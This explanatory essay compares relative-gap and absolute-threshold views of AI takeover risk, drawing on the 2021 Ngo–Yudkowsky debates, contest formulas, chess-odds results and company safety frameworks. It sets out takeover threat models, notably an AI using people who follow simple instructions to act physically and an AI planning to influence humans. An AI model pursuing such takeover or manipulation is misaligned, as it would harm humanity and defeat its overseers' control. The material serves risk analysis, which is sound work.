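# Absolute and relative capability gaps in AI risk, and whether an AI could rely on people following instructions

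## The question and the debate it comes from

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what would make a system dangerous. Some hold that the danger depends on how far the system is ahead of the people, institutions and other machines that could stop it. Others hold that a system becomes dangerous once its general ability reaches a certain level, and that everyone else's abilities then matter little. For both sides, the worst case is an AI that takes control away from humanity or destroys it.

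One such machine might prove theorems far better than any living mathematician but do nothing else. It would have no model of the physical world and no information about the people who run it. Another might be only slightly better than a good professional at the work people give it, but able to learn any field. After a month with organic chemistry or a shipping company's accounts, it would be competent there too. Which of the two would be more dangerous?

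A lead matters only if it is in something that bears on control, such as persuading people, breaking into computers or planning a campaign. The theorem prover is ahead of nobody in these areas, so it seems wrong to name it based only on the size of its lead. The example comes from a written debate in September 2021 between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came close to agreeing about it. Ngo expected that such a system could become superhuman at proofs without acquiring goals about the outside world, and Yudkowsky thought that plausible, though far from guaranteed.

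People disagree about how dangerous the second machine is. Some think the danger depends on the size of its lead. On that view a slight lead is a slight danger, because the machine faces billions of people, many of them with money, allies and a head start. Others think the danger depends on the machine's ability to learn any field. If they are right, its lead is slight only for now, and it may already have passed the point at which other people's skill protects them.

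### Terms

Capability is how well a system performs a stated kind of task under stated conditions. For example, a chess engine's results against grandmasters at five minutes a game are a measure of its capability. Some people doubt that anyone can rank minds, because ability has so many dimensions. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a podcast interview of March 2022, Ngo told Filan that size also has several dimensions, such as height and weight, and that it still makes sense to call a machine bigger than a person. This comparison works well for an AI that is better than people at every task, but it helps less with one that is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, as AI systems usually are.

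Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, including learning to act in domains outside its training. The standard example is the human brain. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from the pessimistic side of the debate, describes general intelligence as whatever lets people do astrophysics and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) with brains that evolved under no pressure to do either. Generality comes in degrees. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is more general than AlphaGo, which played only Go, and both are narrow compared with a person. Ngo gave Filan three signs of generality: coping with a wide range of environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thought they belong together because a system can't do any of them with memorised rules of thumb alone.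 A machine with human-level generality is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

A relative gap is the difference or ratio between an AI's capability and that of whoever could stop it. Suppose an AI needs a day to find a way into a bank's network. It has no lead over a security team that finds and closes such holes within an hour, but the same AI has a long lead over a team that takes a month. Any statement about a gap therefore needs a comparator, meaning whoever the AI is measured against, which could be one person, an institution, or humanity with its own AI tools.

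An absolute threshold is a level of capability or generality at which a system becomes dangerous, however capable others are. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a machine that produces more wealth the further its owner turns a dial, until the atmosphere ignites at some unmarked setting. Other people's capabilities do not change that setting. He compared narrow AI to a nuclear power station, which has its own dangers but no such dial.

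Compliance means doing what an instruction says, for whatever reason. A laboratory technician who mixes two samples in response to an emailed request has complied, whether the technician trusted the sender, wanted the fee or didn't stop to think.

### The 2021 conversations

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two conversations on 5 and 8 September 2021, by text on Discord, a chat platform. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and by March 2022 he was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated, while other researchers read along and commented. The editors corrected typos, moved some messages for clarity and removed a few names, but otherwise left the logs intact. Bensinger's *2021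 MIRI Conversations* collects these logs and those of the discussions that followed in chronological order.

The chat logs are good evidence of where two informed people disagreed, but much weaker evidence of who was right. They are awkward to cite because the participants think aloud, retract sentences and get tired. They argue mostly from analogies and thought experiments, and many of their examples have aged because the language model they could discuss was GPT-3. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any one reply as his main argument, because he had fitted his replies to the questions Ngo happened to ask.

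The dispute about AI's danger grew out of one about its usefulness. Yudkowsky began by saying alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work on it. His hope depends on having an AI that is good enough to help but not yet good enough to be a threat.

Yudkowsky doubted that such an AI could do enough. In his best case, only a few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. One of them would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. His usual example was releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. He chose it to convey the scale of action needed and said he did not plan to do it. Ngo instead proposed a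 breakthrough in alignment research as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky remarked that he could build a very safe rock if a rock could save the world, but the need for a pivotal act sets a minimum on what a useful AI must be able to do.

Late in the second conversation, Ngo pointed out that machines already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world. He asked what separates "human-level chess players and human-level galaxy-colonisers". Both are at the human level, so the difference must lie in the kind of ability rather than in a lead over humans. Yudkowsky replied that one part of it is domain generality, which a system achieves by learning new domains.

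Ngo was not strictly a proponent of the relative view. In November 2021 Rohin Shah, who wrote an alignment research newsletter, drafted a summary of the debate and sent it to Ngo and Yudkowsky. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces the corrections he received. Ngo wrote that not every AGI could destroy the world, since humans are general intelligences too. He suggested saying that Yudkowsky was talking about "some level of general intelligence which leads to destruction", and that he himself was talking about what people could do with systems less general or less agentic than that. (An agentic system pursues goals over long periods through its own actions.) Ngo was thus willing to talk in terms of a dangerous level, but he disputed how much useful work AI could do before reaching it.

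At the end of one of the later sessions, Soares said the disagreement depended on two questions. The first was whether "deep generality" is a sound concept, and whether it quickly takes AI systems from harmless to frightening. The second was how easily people could end the period of greatest risk, for instance through politics or with help from only the harmless systems.

A reader's comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay in which a computational physicist argues that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity, states the relative view plainly. The commenter wrote that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on its capabilities "relative to those of the other agents", and that their absolute level doesn't matter. The commenter therefore worried much more about capability being concentrated in a few hands than about its growth. Another reader objected that general-purpose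 systems tend to improve at many tasks together, as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, so a single system might surpass the best human specialists in every field. The commenter granted the possibility but answered that such a system would also have to beat the other AI systems, including specialised ones. Much of the exchange is about which rivals the system should be compared with, so the two readers could largely agree on how it would compare with humans and still disagree about whether it could take over.

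The physicist's essay also contains a version of Ngo's remark about humans, that there are already eight billion general intelligences on Earth and none of them is capable of world domination. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks human-level generality is enough by itself. It does less to decide between the two views, because both can explain it. The relative view's explanation is that every person lives among equals, while the threshold view's is that the dangerous level lies somewhere above an individual human.

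### An AI without a body

A common doubt about the threshold view is that a computer program, however clever, has no body with which to act. One response is that an AI could act through people, without a large lead in capability over anyone. The argument is that a sufficiently general system will learn how people behave, because people are part of the world it learns about, and that one of the most dependable things it can learn is that people carry out simple instructions. It can therefore bring about large effects in the physical world by splitting a plan into simple steps and having different people carry them out.

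The conversations contain pieces of this argument. In September, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligent designer of nanomachines is not obviously safer if a human reads its output and retypes it into an email to the lab. In the November discussion with Shah, he imagined a system that absorbs a huge amount of text and games, comes to understand that some of its problems involve the "Things That Generate Text", namely people, and starts to make plans that take them into account. Shah expected this to happen eventually, but not as quickly as Yudkowsky did.

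The argument bears on the choice between gap and threshold. On the relative view, people are among the defenders. If the argument is sound, the system also acts through these people, and some of them could help it without knowing there was a threat.

### What depends on the answer

If the gap matters, then strengthening the defenders lowers the risk, whether through better network security, closer monitoring or more capable AI for the people keeping watch. *The bullseye framework* describes a future in which every rogue AI faces a thousand safe ones of equal power. Raising the general level of capability would not change that balance, because the next, stronger rogue would face a thousand stronger safe AIs. In the physicist's view, failed takeover attempts even help, because people learn from each one what to look for, which makes the next attempt harder.

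If a threshold matters, stronger defenders do not solve the problem, and developers have only two kinds of measure left. They can limit the system, by keeping it narrow or stopping short of the dangerous level, or they can get its aims right, so that it does not set out to do harm even past that level. On the relative view, the spread of capability is mostly reassuring, because it keeps any one party from getting far ahead. On the threshold view, every additional owner of a sufficiently general system is another chance for somebody to push it past the dangerous level, which is why Yudkowsky gave the world no more than two years after the first AGI. The two camps would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether companies may publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

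Shah's position doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He thought that several of the precautions under discussion, such as having an AI write plans without carrying them out, would not solve the underlying problem but would raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. A threshold that people can raise with sensible precautions is not fully absolute. Shah also saw a real chance that these precautions would raise it far enough for an AI below the dangerous level to perform a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky doubted from the start.

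## How a capability gap or threshold can be measured

Two people can agree about how capable every existing AI system is and still disagree about what happens when the defenders get stronger. To make the disagreement precise, each view can be written as a formula for P, the probability that an AI wins a conflict with whoever is trying to stop it. The formulas require numbers for capability, and it is hard to say what such numbers would mean.

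### Scales with and without a zero

"Ten times more capable" makes sense only if capability, like length, has a true zero, a point at which there is none of it. A ten-metre plank is ten times as long as a one-metre plank, and the ratio is the same in feet because both scales start from no length. Zero in Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

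Some measures of performance have a true zero. If an AI finds a flaw in a program in one hour and a security team needs ten, the AI is ten times as fast at that task under those conditions. This doesn't make it ten times as capable, because the team might never find a subtler flaw that takes the AI two hours. Test scores don't have a true zero. A candidate who scores zero on a hard mathematics paper still knows some mathematics, and an easier paper would change the ratio between any two candidates' marks. A scale without a true zero can still be used to rank systems and, if it is well made, to compare the differences between them.

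Chess ratings are the best-known scale of this kind. The mathematics magazine Plus explains the formula behind them, called Elo after its inventor:

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is a player's rating minus the opponent's. The formula gives an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win. The expected score is 0.5 for equally rated players, 0.76 for a player with a 200-point lead, and 0.91 for one with a 400-point lead. Because the score depends only on D, a player rated 1400 has the same prospects against one rated 1000 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2400, and adding a thousand points to every rating would change no prediction. Course notes from the University at Buffalo call this property "additive invariance", and it means that a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400.

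Elo ratings do yield a different kind of ratio. The chess site Lichess suggests dividing a player's rating by 400, raising 10 to that power and calling the result the player's quality. Expected points are then proportional to quality, so a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, which is what "ten times more capable" could mean in chess. That definition relies on a long record of games, and nobody has such a record for conflicts between an AI and humanity.

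### A formula for each view

Economists who study contests such as lawsuits, election campaigns and wars use formulas that turn each side's effort into its chance of winning. The most common is the ratio form. With A for the AI's capability and H for that of the humans defending against it, the ratio form is:

P = A/(A + H)

When A and H are equal, each side has an even chance, and doubling both leaves the chances unchanged. In economics, A and H stand for resources committed, such as money or troops, so using them for capability extends their original meaning.

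A relative view can also be expressed in a difference form, where the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, along the same S-shaped curve as in Elo. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with the ratio form. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to any opponent that makes an effort, however small, while in the difference form it keeps some chance. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on uniform ground with full information. He preferred the difference form where the losers have refuges, information is imperfect and the winner gets tired or distracted. A conflict between an AI and people scattered over a planet looks more like the conditions he described for the difference form.

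Skaperdas (1996) derived both forms from axioms in *Contest success functions*, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions* that taking logarithms turns one into the other. Mathematics therefore does not settle which form is right. For the dispute about AI, the choice matters less than the fact that in both forms P falls whenever H rises.

The threshold view needs a formula without H in it:

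P = 1/(1 + e^(−(A − T)))

T is the dangerous level of capability, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. P is close to zero when A is well below T, reaches one half when A equals T, and approaches one as A rises further above T. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, but it compares A with a fixed level instead of an opponent's rating. The formula doesn't explain why such a level should exist, and people who believe in one usually appeal to the effects of generality.

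### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this comparison are illustrative, since nobody has measured A, H or T. Suppose the dangerous level T is 8.

An AI with a capability of 4 faces defenders with a capability of 1. The ratio form gives it a 0.80 chance of winning, because it is four times as capable. The threshold form gives it a 0.02 chance, because 4 is far below the threshold of 8. Some years later the AI has reached 10 and the defenders, who have improved much faster, have reached 9. The AI's chance of winning has now fallen to 0.53 under the ratio form but risen to 0.88 under the threshold form.

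This history cannot show which view is correct, because A and H both changed. A better test would keep the AI at 10 and raise the defenders to 20. The ratio form then drops to 0.33, while the threshold form stays at 0.88. Strengthening the defenders without changing the AI therefore lowers the risk under the ratio view but not under the threshold view. This is hard to test in practice because defenders become stronger partly by using the same AI systems they may one day have to stop, so H tends to rise with A.

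The formulas also differ in what they require of the scale. Adding 10 to A, H and T doesn't change any result of the threshold form, but it moves the ratio form's first result from 0.80 to 0.56, because a ratio depends on where zero is. Anyone who says an AI is several times as capable as the defenders is assuming that the scale has a true zero, usually without saying so.

Many people combine the two views. They think there is a dangerous level, but that better defences raise it. In this mixed form, T rises with H, for example as T = 7.8 + 0.2H, which keeps T at 8 when H is 1. The table adds this form to the comparison.

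| AI (A) | Defenders (H) | Ratio form | Threshold form, T = 8 | Mixed form, T = 7.8 + 0.2H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

In the mixed form, a stronger AI is more dangerous and a stronger defence helps. The number multiplying H measures how much it helps. If the number is 0, the threshold is absolute. If it is 1, so that T = 7 + H, only the AI's lead, A − H, matters, and the AI needs a lead of 7 for an even chance. Shah's position in the 2021 discussions, that sensible precautions raise the fatal level of intelligence, implies that the number is above 0. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about how large the number is and whether T stops rising once the AI is capable enough.

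Absolute levels can also matter in a contest between equals. Jia and colleagues describe a variant of the ratio form that allows for stalemate, P = A/(s + A + H), where s is a constant. With s = 1 and both sides at 1, each side wins with probability 1/3, and the probability of stalemate is also 1/3. With both sides at 10, each wins with probability 0.48, and the probability of stalemate falls to 0.05. The AI's chance of winning rises even though it has no lead in either case. If most conflicts between weak parties end with nobody in control, raising everyone's capability together is more harmful than the plain ratio form implies.

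### Chess with missing pieces

An AI that tried to take control would probably start with less money, hardware and manpower than the people opposing it, and would have to make up for this with skill. Contest theory can represent skill as a multiplier on the resources each side uses, so a side that is four times as effective needs only a quarter of the resources to match its opponent. Chess is one of the few areas where people have measured how far skill can make up for fewer resources, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting the game without a piece.

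*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes a match on 29 November 2025 in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program with versions adapted to play at odds, played 31 games without one of its rooks. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2166, well above most club players. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. The program moved at blitz speed, playing up to twelve games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so the program performed like a player rated 2321 even without the rook.

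The organisers estimate that a human with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400, the level of an International Master, to break even against it in slow chess, and that a human with an extra knight needs about 2600. No human won a game with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as judged by another chess engine.

With less time to think, people do much worse. At about three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, the program started without one rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. That is a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above the Jerusalem result. According to the forum post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost a rook-odds match 9.5 to 4.5, although he moved first in eight of the fourteen games.

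The grandmaster Larry Kaufman tried a larger handicap in early 2026. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), he reports offering $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight. The program scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, mostly against International Masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14 after a losing first day. The runner-up scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

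These results show that a large enough advantage in skill can outweigh a large shortage of material, and that how much material it can outweigh depends heavily on how much time the weaker player has. They apply only partly to conflicts outside chess. In chess both sides see the whole board, nobody can call for help or change the rules, and the program's developers could tune it over many games played with a material handicap. An AI attempting a takeover would have no comparable practice. Chess can help us estimate how large a lead has to be, but not whether an absolute threshold exists, because the opponent's strength affects the result of every game.

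*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models the chance that a weaker AI system successfully supervises a stronger one as a function of the Elo gap between them.

### Choosing the comparator

The choice of comparator can change which side a formula favours. In the ratio form, an AI at 4 has a 0.80 chance against one defender at 1. Against ten such defenders its chance is 4/14, or 0.29.

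Whether the ten work together can matter as much as their number. Hirshleifer's general ratio form raises each side's effort to a power, which represents how strongly the contest favours the larger force. With a power of 2, the AI has a 0.14 chance against ten defenders who pool their efforts, since 4²/(4² + 10²) = 0.14. If the same ten compete separately, its chance is 4²/(4² + 10 × 1²), or 0.62. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why "humanity" is an ambiguous comparator, because eight billion people would be a formidable opponent if they acted together but they seldom do.

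Authors choose very different comparators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for a system that does at least as well as 99 in every 100 skilled adults at many kinds of work that need no body. This compares the system with one very able person, so a system could meet the standard and still be far weaker than a government with its own AI. The choice of comparator affects what people recommend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

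For misuse, researchers usually compare people who have the AI with people who don't. They give one group an AI system and another group ordinary search engines and textbooks, then compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. The difference is called uplift. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to judge whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case of this sort. Uplift is a relative measure, because better textbooks would shrink it without any change to the AI.

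### Capability as many quantities

Every formula so far treats capability as one number, which is only roughly right even in chess. A single rating should hold against all opponents, but the Jerusalem program performed at 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against the titled players. The program is configured for an opponent strong enough to score half the points, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

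The problem is much larger outside chess. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and that there are too many kinds of goal and environment to weigh against each other without being arbitrary. One scoring model might give a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, while an equally plausible model gives a very different score. They note that language models already beat the average person on IQ tests without having the broad abilities people associate with a high score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to keep combining superhuman skill at some tasks with failures that few humans would make.

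This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because if there is no single quantity A, there is no single gap between A and H and no single point at which A crosses T. Ngo's comparison with physical size does little to solve it, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect few machines to outperform people at everything.

Their objection is weaker against a narrower measure. They accept that generality can be judged relative to the goals and environments that interest someone, and in a dispute about AI taking control the relevant goals are fairly clear. They include breaking into computers, persuading people and carrying out long plans, but not folding laundry. It is still difficult to determine how these abilities combine. Suppose an AI scores 9 at hacking and 2 at persuasion, and its defenders score 5 at each. The AI's average is slightly higher, 5.5 to 5, but the average doesn't show how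 its position depends on its plan. It leads by 4 if the plan requires only hacking, but it is 3 points short on something it needs if the plan also requires persuasion.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by its oddest mistakes. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent at classifying images. A defender who concludes from an AI's absurd error that it cannot plan a cyberattack makes the same mistake as someone who infers general ability from an IQ test.

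### Subtracting control from capability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper dated October 2026, write the relative view as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. G is the "capability–control gap". C_control is a broader comparator than a person or a rival machine, since it includes such things as access permissions and the authority to switch a system off.

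The paper states that capability and control have no common scale, and it uses the equation only as conceptual shorthand. Converting each to a score between 0 and 1 would not help, because two unrelated scores do not become comparable by having the same range. The choice of units can even determine whether the gap is growing. Suppose, for illustration, that capability rises from 50 to 60 while control rises from 40 to 45, so the gap widens from 10 to 15. In units half the size, the same increase in control is from 80 to 90, and the gap stays at −30.

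Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin, while a constant one may have been unsafe from the start. In a total score, improvements elsewhere can mask a single unprotected route to disaster, so they prefer to check each kind of failure separately. They allow for a critical value of G beyond which control is inadequate, but they give no number for it. This value is a threshold on the gap, not on the AI's capability alone, so it is compatible with the relative view.

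### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies use more practical thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each require stronger safeguards once a model has specific dangerous capabilities, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. None of them uses general intelligence as the trigger, partly because a model might become able to help with a biological weapon before anyone would call it AGI.

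*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes such capability thresholds from limits on computing power and limits on risk. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute is easy to check but is a poor guide to what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

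In the formulas above, a risk threshold is a limit on P and a capability threshold is a limit on A. Converting one into the other requires deciding whether risk depends on absolute or relative capability. Suppose society accepts a P of at most 0.05. In the threshold form with T = 8, A must stay below about 5.1, however capable the defenders are. In the ratio form, A must stay below one nineteenth of H, so the permitted level rises as the defenders improve.

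Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the second calculation. Shah and colleagues define a capability threshold as a level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". They expect the thresholds to change because AI is part of a wider societal infrastructure that is adapting to more capable AI. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example of how this could happen. A model that writes malicious code will probably do no damage to well-monitored critical infrastructure if most basic security products catch the code. An evaluator can therefore set the threshold by testing the model against the security products in use now, or those that will be in use the following year. As those products improve, a model needs more skill to be dangerous.

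These frameworks are not evidence for the relative view of AI takeover. Their thresholds mark where developers should add safeguards, which may be well before disaster is likely. Shah and colleagues also use these terms only for thresholds that concern people misusing a model. They treat misalignment, in which the AI itself works against its developers, as a separate problem, and say that a system becomes harder to supervise as its lead over the supervisor widens.

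How far adaptation can raise a threshold probably depends on the kind of attack. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, which would leave fewer of last year's flaws for a model to exploit. They describe defence as especially difficult in biology. In the mixed formula, the number multiplying H might therefore be fairly large for attacks on computers and close to zero for an engineered pathogen.

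## How generality could create a danger threshold

The threshold formula includes a dangerous level, T, but doesn't explain why such a level would exist. Most abilities improve gradually, and a slightly better system is usually only slightly riskier. Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change because he thinks that learning to do one hard kind of task well enough gives a system much of what it needs for many others, including dealing with people.

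### From one hard task to many

A hard task such as developing a vaccine involves many smaller problems, including working out a protein's shape, choosing the next experiment and noticing when a result makes no sense. A system could in principle have a separate trick for each. Yudkowsky thinks training will usually produce shared methods first, because it adjusts a system little by little towards whatever scores better, and a method that helps with fifty subproblems raises the score on all fifty.

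His evidence is the human brain, which natural selection shaped for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, not for building nuclear power stations. He said people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex".

Shared methods also work on tasks a system wasn't trained on. Yudkowsky's example is a system that learns to drive red cars. It will be able to drive a blue car without ever having seen one, because almost nothing about driving depends on the paint. Its makers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they would struggle to build a system that could drive red cars well and couldn't drive blue ones.

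Such methods could also extend to people. An AI that designs nanomachines has to form hypotheses about the physical world, plan ways to test them and abandon assumptions that fail. Yudkowsky asked why anything that powerful would not also notice that the world contains humans. He accepted that an AI might design nanomachines without being good at manipulating people, but he didn't know how to build such an AI and thought other kinds would be easier to develop.

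This reasoning underlies his answer to Ngo that domain generality separates a chess player from a coloniser of galaxies. A chess program can improve for decades without getting any closer to colonising galaxies if nothing it learns is useful outside chess.

How widely the argument applies depends on how much different tasks have in common. Driving a red car and driving a blue one are almost the same task, but it is much less obvious that proving theorems and manipulating people are similar. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities share will overestimate how separate they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

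He also roughly estimated where the threshold might be. He usually describes the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very small, but here he thought it mattered. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were at the village idiot's level, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He later cited John von Neumann, a mathematician who also held political opinions and helped develop the theory of rational choice, as a sign that very able minds begin to reflect on their own goals.

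One mathematician is weak evidence for a general rule. Also, no human genius has taken over the world, so an AI at that level would need some further advantage to be a threat. Yudkowsky answers that its owners could give it one by running it on more hardware. He expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and an AGI that would destroy the world if somebody scaled it up.

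### Where a model of people could come from

To make use of people, a system needs a human model, meaning whatever inside the system lets it predict what people will believe, say or do. Yudkowsky described two ways such a model could arise.

The first is the human case, where he thinks modelling people came before much of our generality. Once our ancestors were clever enough to scheme, the ones who could predict their rivals had more children. They could then use the same ability to model their own minds, which made them reflective, and reflection helped them think about everything else. If this is right, modelling people can lead to general intelligence as well as result from it.

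The second is the scenario that Shah and Yudkowsky discussed in November 2021. They started with a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being told the rules, and supposed that its makers trained a much larger version on video games, puzzles, robotics, text and images. Playing games pushes the system's planning past one threshold, and solving many different problems pushes its ability to combine knowledge past another. It also reads hundreds of terabytes of web pages, learning both the facts in them and a great deal about the people who wrote them. Together, these changes lead it to make plans to influence people. Yudkowsky saw this as the same kind of step as learning how enemies behave in Super Mario Brothers, except that people are far more complicated and have plans of their own.

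Language models learn about people more directly. They are first trained to predict text, most of which people wrote, and knowing what people believe and want improves those predictions. Ngo had suggested judging whether an AI would come to model humans by comparing the extra reward from doing so with the extra reward from getting better at its main task. An AI that designs nanomachines might gain little from modelling humans, whereas modelling humans is a large part of a language model's main task.

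In the scenario for Shah, the system's understanding of people and its ability to plan combine suddenly, which surprises its makers. But language models could imitate people's opinions and moods years before they could carry out long plans. One could conclude that the threshold still exists but now depends on planning, so a system that already understands people would become dangerous as soon as it could plan well enough. One could also conclude that there is no longer a threshold, because the two abilities arrive years apart and developers can watch each of them improve.

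The history of chatbots rules out the simplest version of the threshold, in which an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it has some understanding of people. But the danger could still jump when the last component arrives. Whether it does depends on whether the remaining abilities improve gradually, and on whether gradual improvement has gradual effects.

### Memorising and understanding

In 2021 Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a vast store of shallow patterns, and general intelligence as something deeper. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between the two, like the range from less to more intelligent animals. He argued that a system that memorises more and more patterns eventually has to represent them abstractly and use some parts to infer others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo admitted that his view deserved less credit for fitting the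 success of language models because he had adopted it after that success.

Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires more understanding. But he doubted that systems built like GPT-3 could get far enough along the spectrum to match human depth, because older kinds of neural network had trouble with even shallower patterns. By this point the two disagreed less about whether a spectrum exists than about how far existing methods could go along it.

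Ngo also suggested that a partially general system might do good science for a few hours or days but lose track of its work after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember things for that long. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something similar with its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists the best results for each year: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. The time horizon grew more than a thousandfold in four years, but the systems passed through every length in between, as one would expect from Ngo's spectrum.

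### Smooth causes and sudden effects

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the curve is fairly smooth. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a smooth cause can still have a sudden effect. Their example is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called the multiplication factor. The reaction dies out if this factor is below one, but grows until something stops it if the factor is above one. Adding a little uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing the physics of each collision.

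If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves about 43 after a thousand generations, while a factor of 1.01 leaves about 21 billion.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research could work like this if AI systems become able to build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The comparison shows that such thresholds are possible, but not that AI has one or where it would be. Physicists can calculate the multiplication factor for a given lump of uranium, whereas the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes researchers as "flying blind" about how close AI is to any critical point.

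Gradual improvement could also have a sudden effect on an AI's ability to complete long plans. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the 2021 discussion, pointed out that making fewer errors per step could help disproportionately in work that requires long chains of reasoning, such as engineering, management and persuasion. If any error ruins the plan and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a thousand-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only single steps would see almost no difference between the three systems. Real plans can survive some errors because planners can notice and correct them, but the people threatened by a harmful plan can also notice those errors and respond.

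Under both mechanisms, the danger still depends on other people's abilities. A system that improves itself faster and faster becomes dangerous by getting far ahead of everyone else, so the threshold in its growth produces a relative gap. According to the supplement, its main argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world "until they surpass us", not that there be any thresholds. Whether they surpass us depends on our abilities as well as theirs. The supplement uses thresholds mainly to argue that people should act early, since there may be little time left once the danger is obvious.

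### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known evidence for a threshold in intelligence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only our species has been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a modest increase in the same basic machinery can have enormous effects, and that this could also happen with AI.

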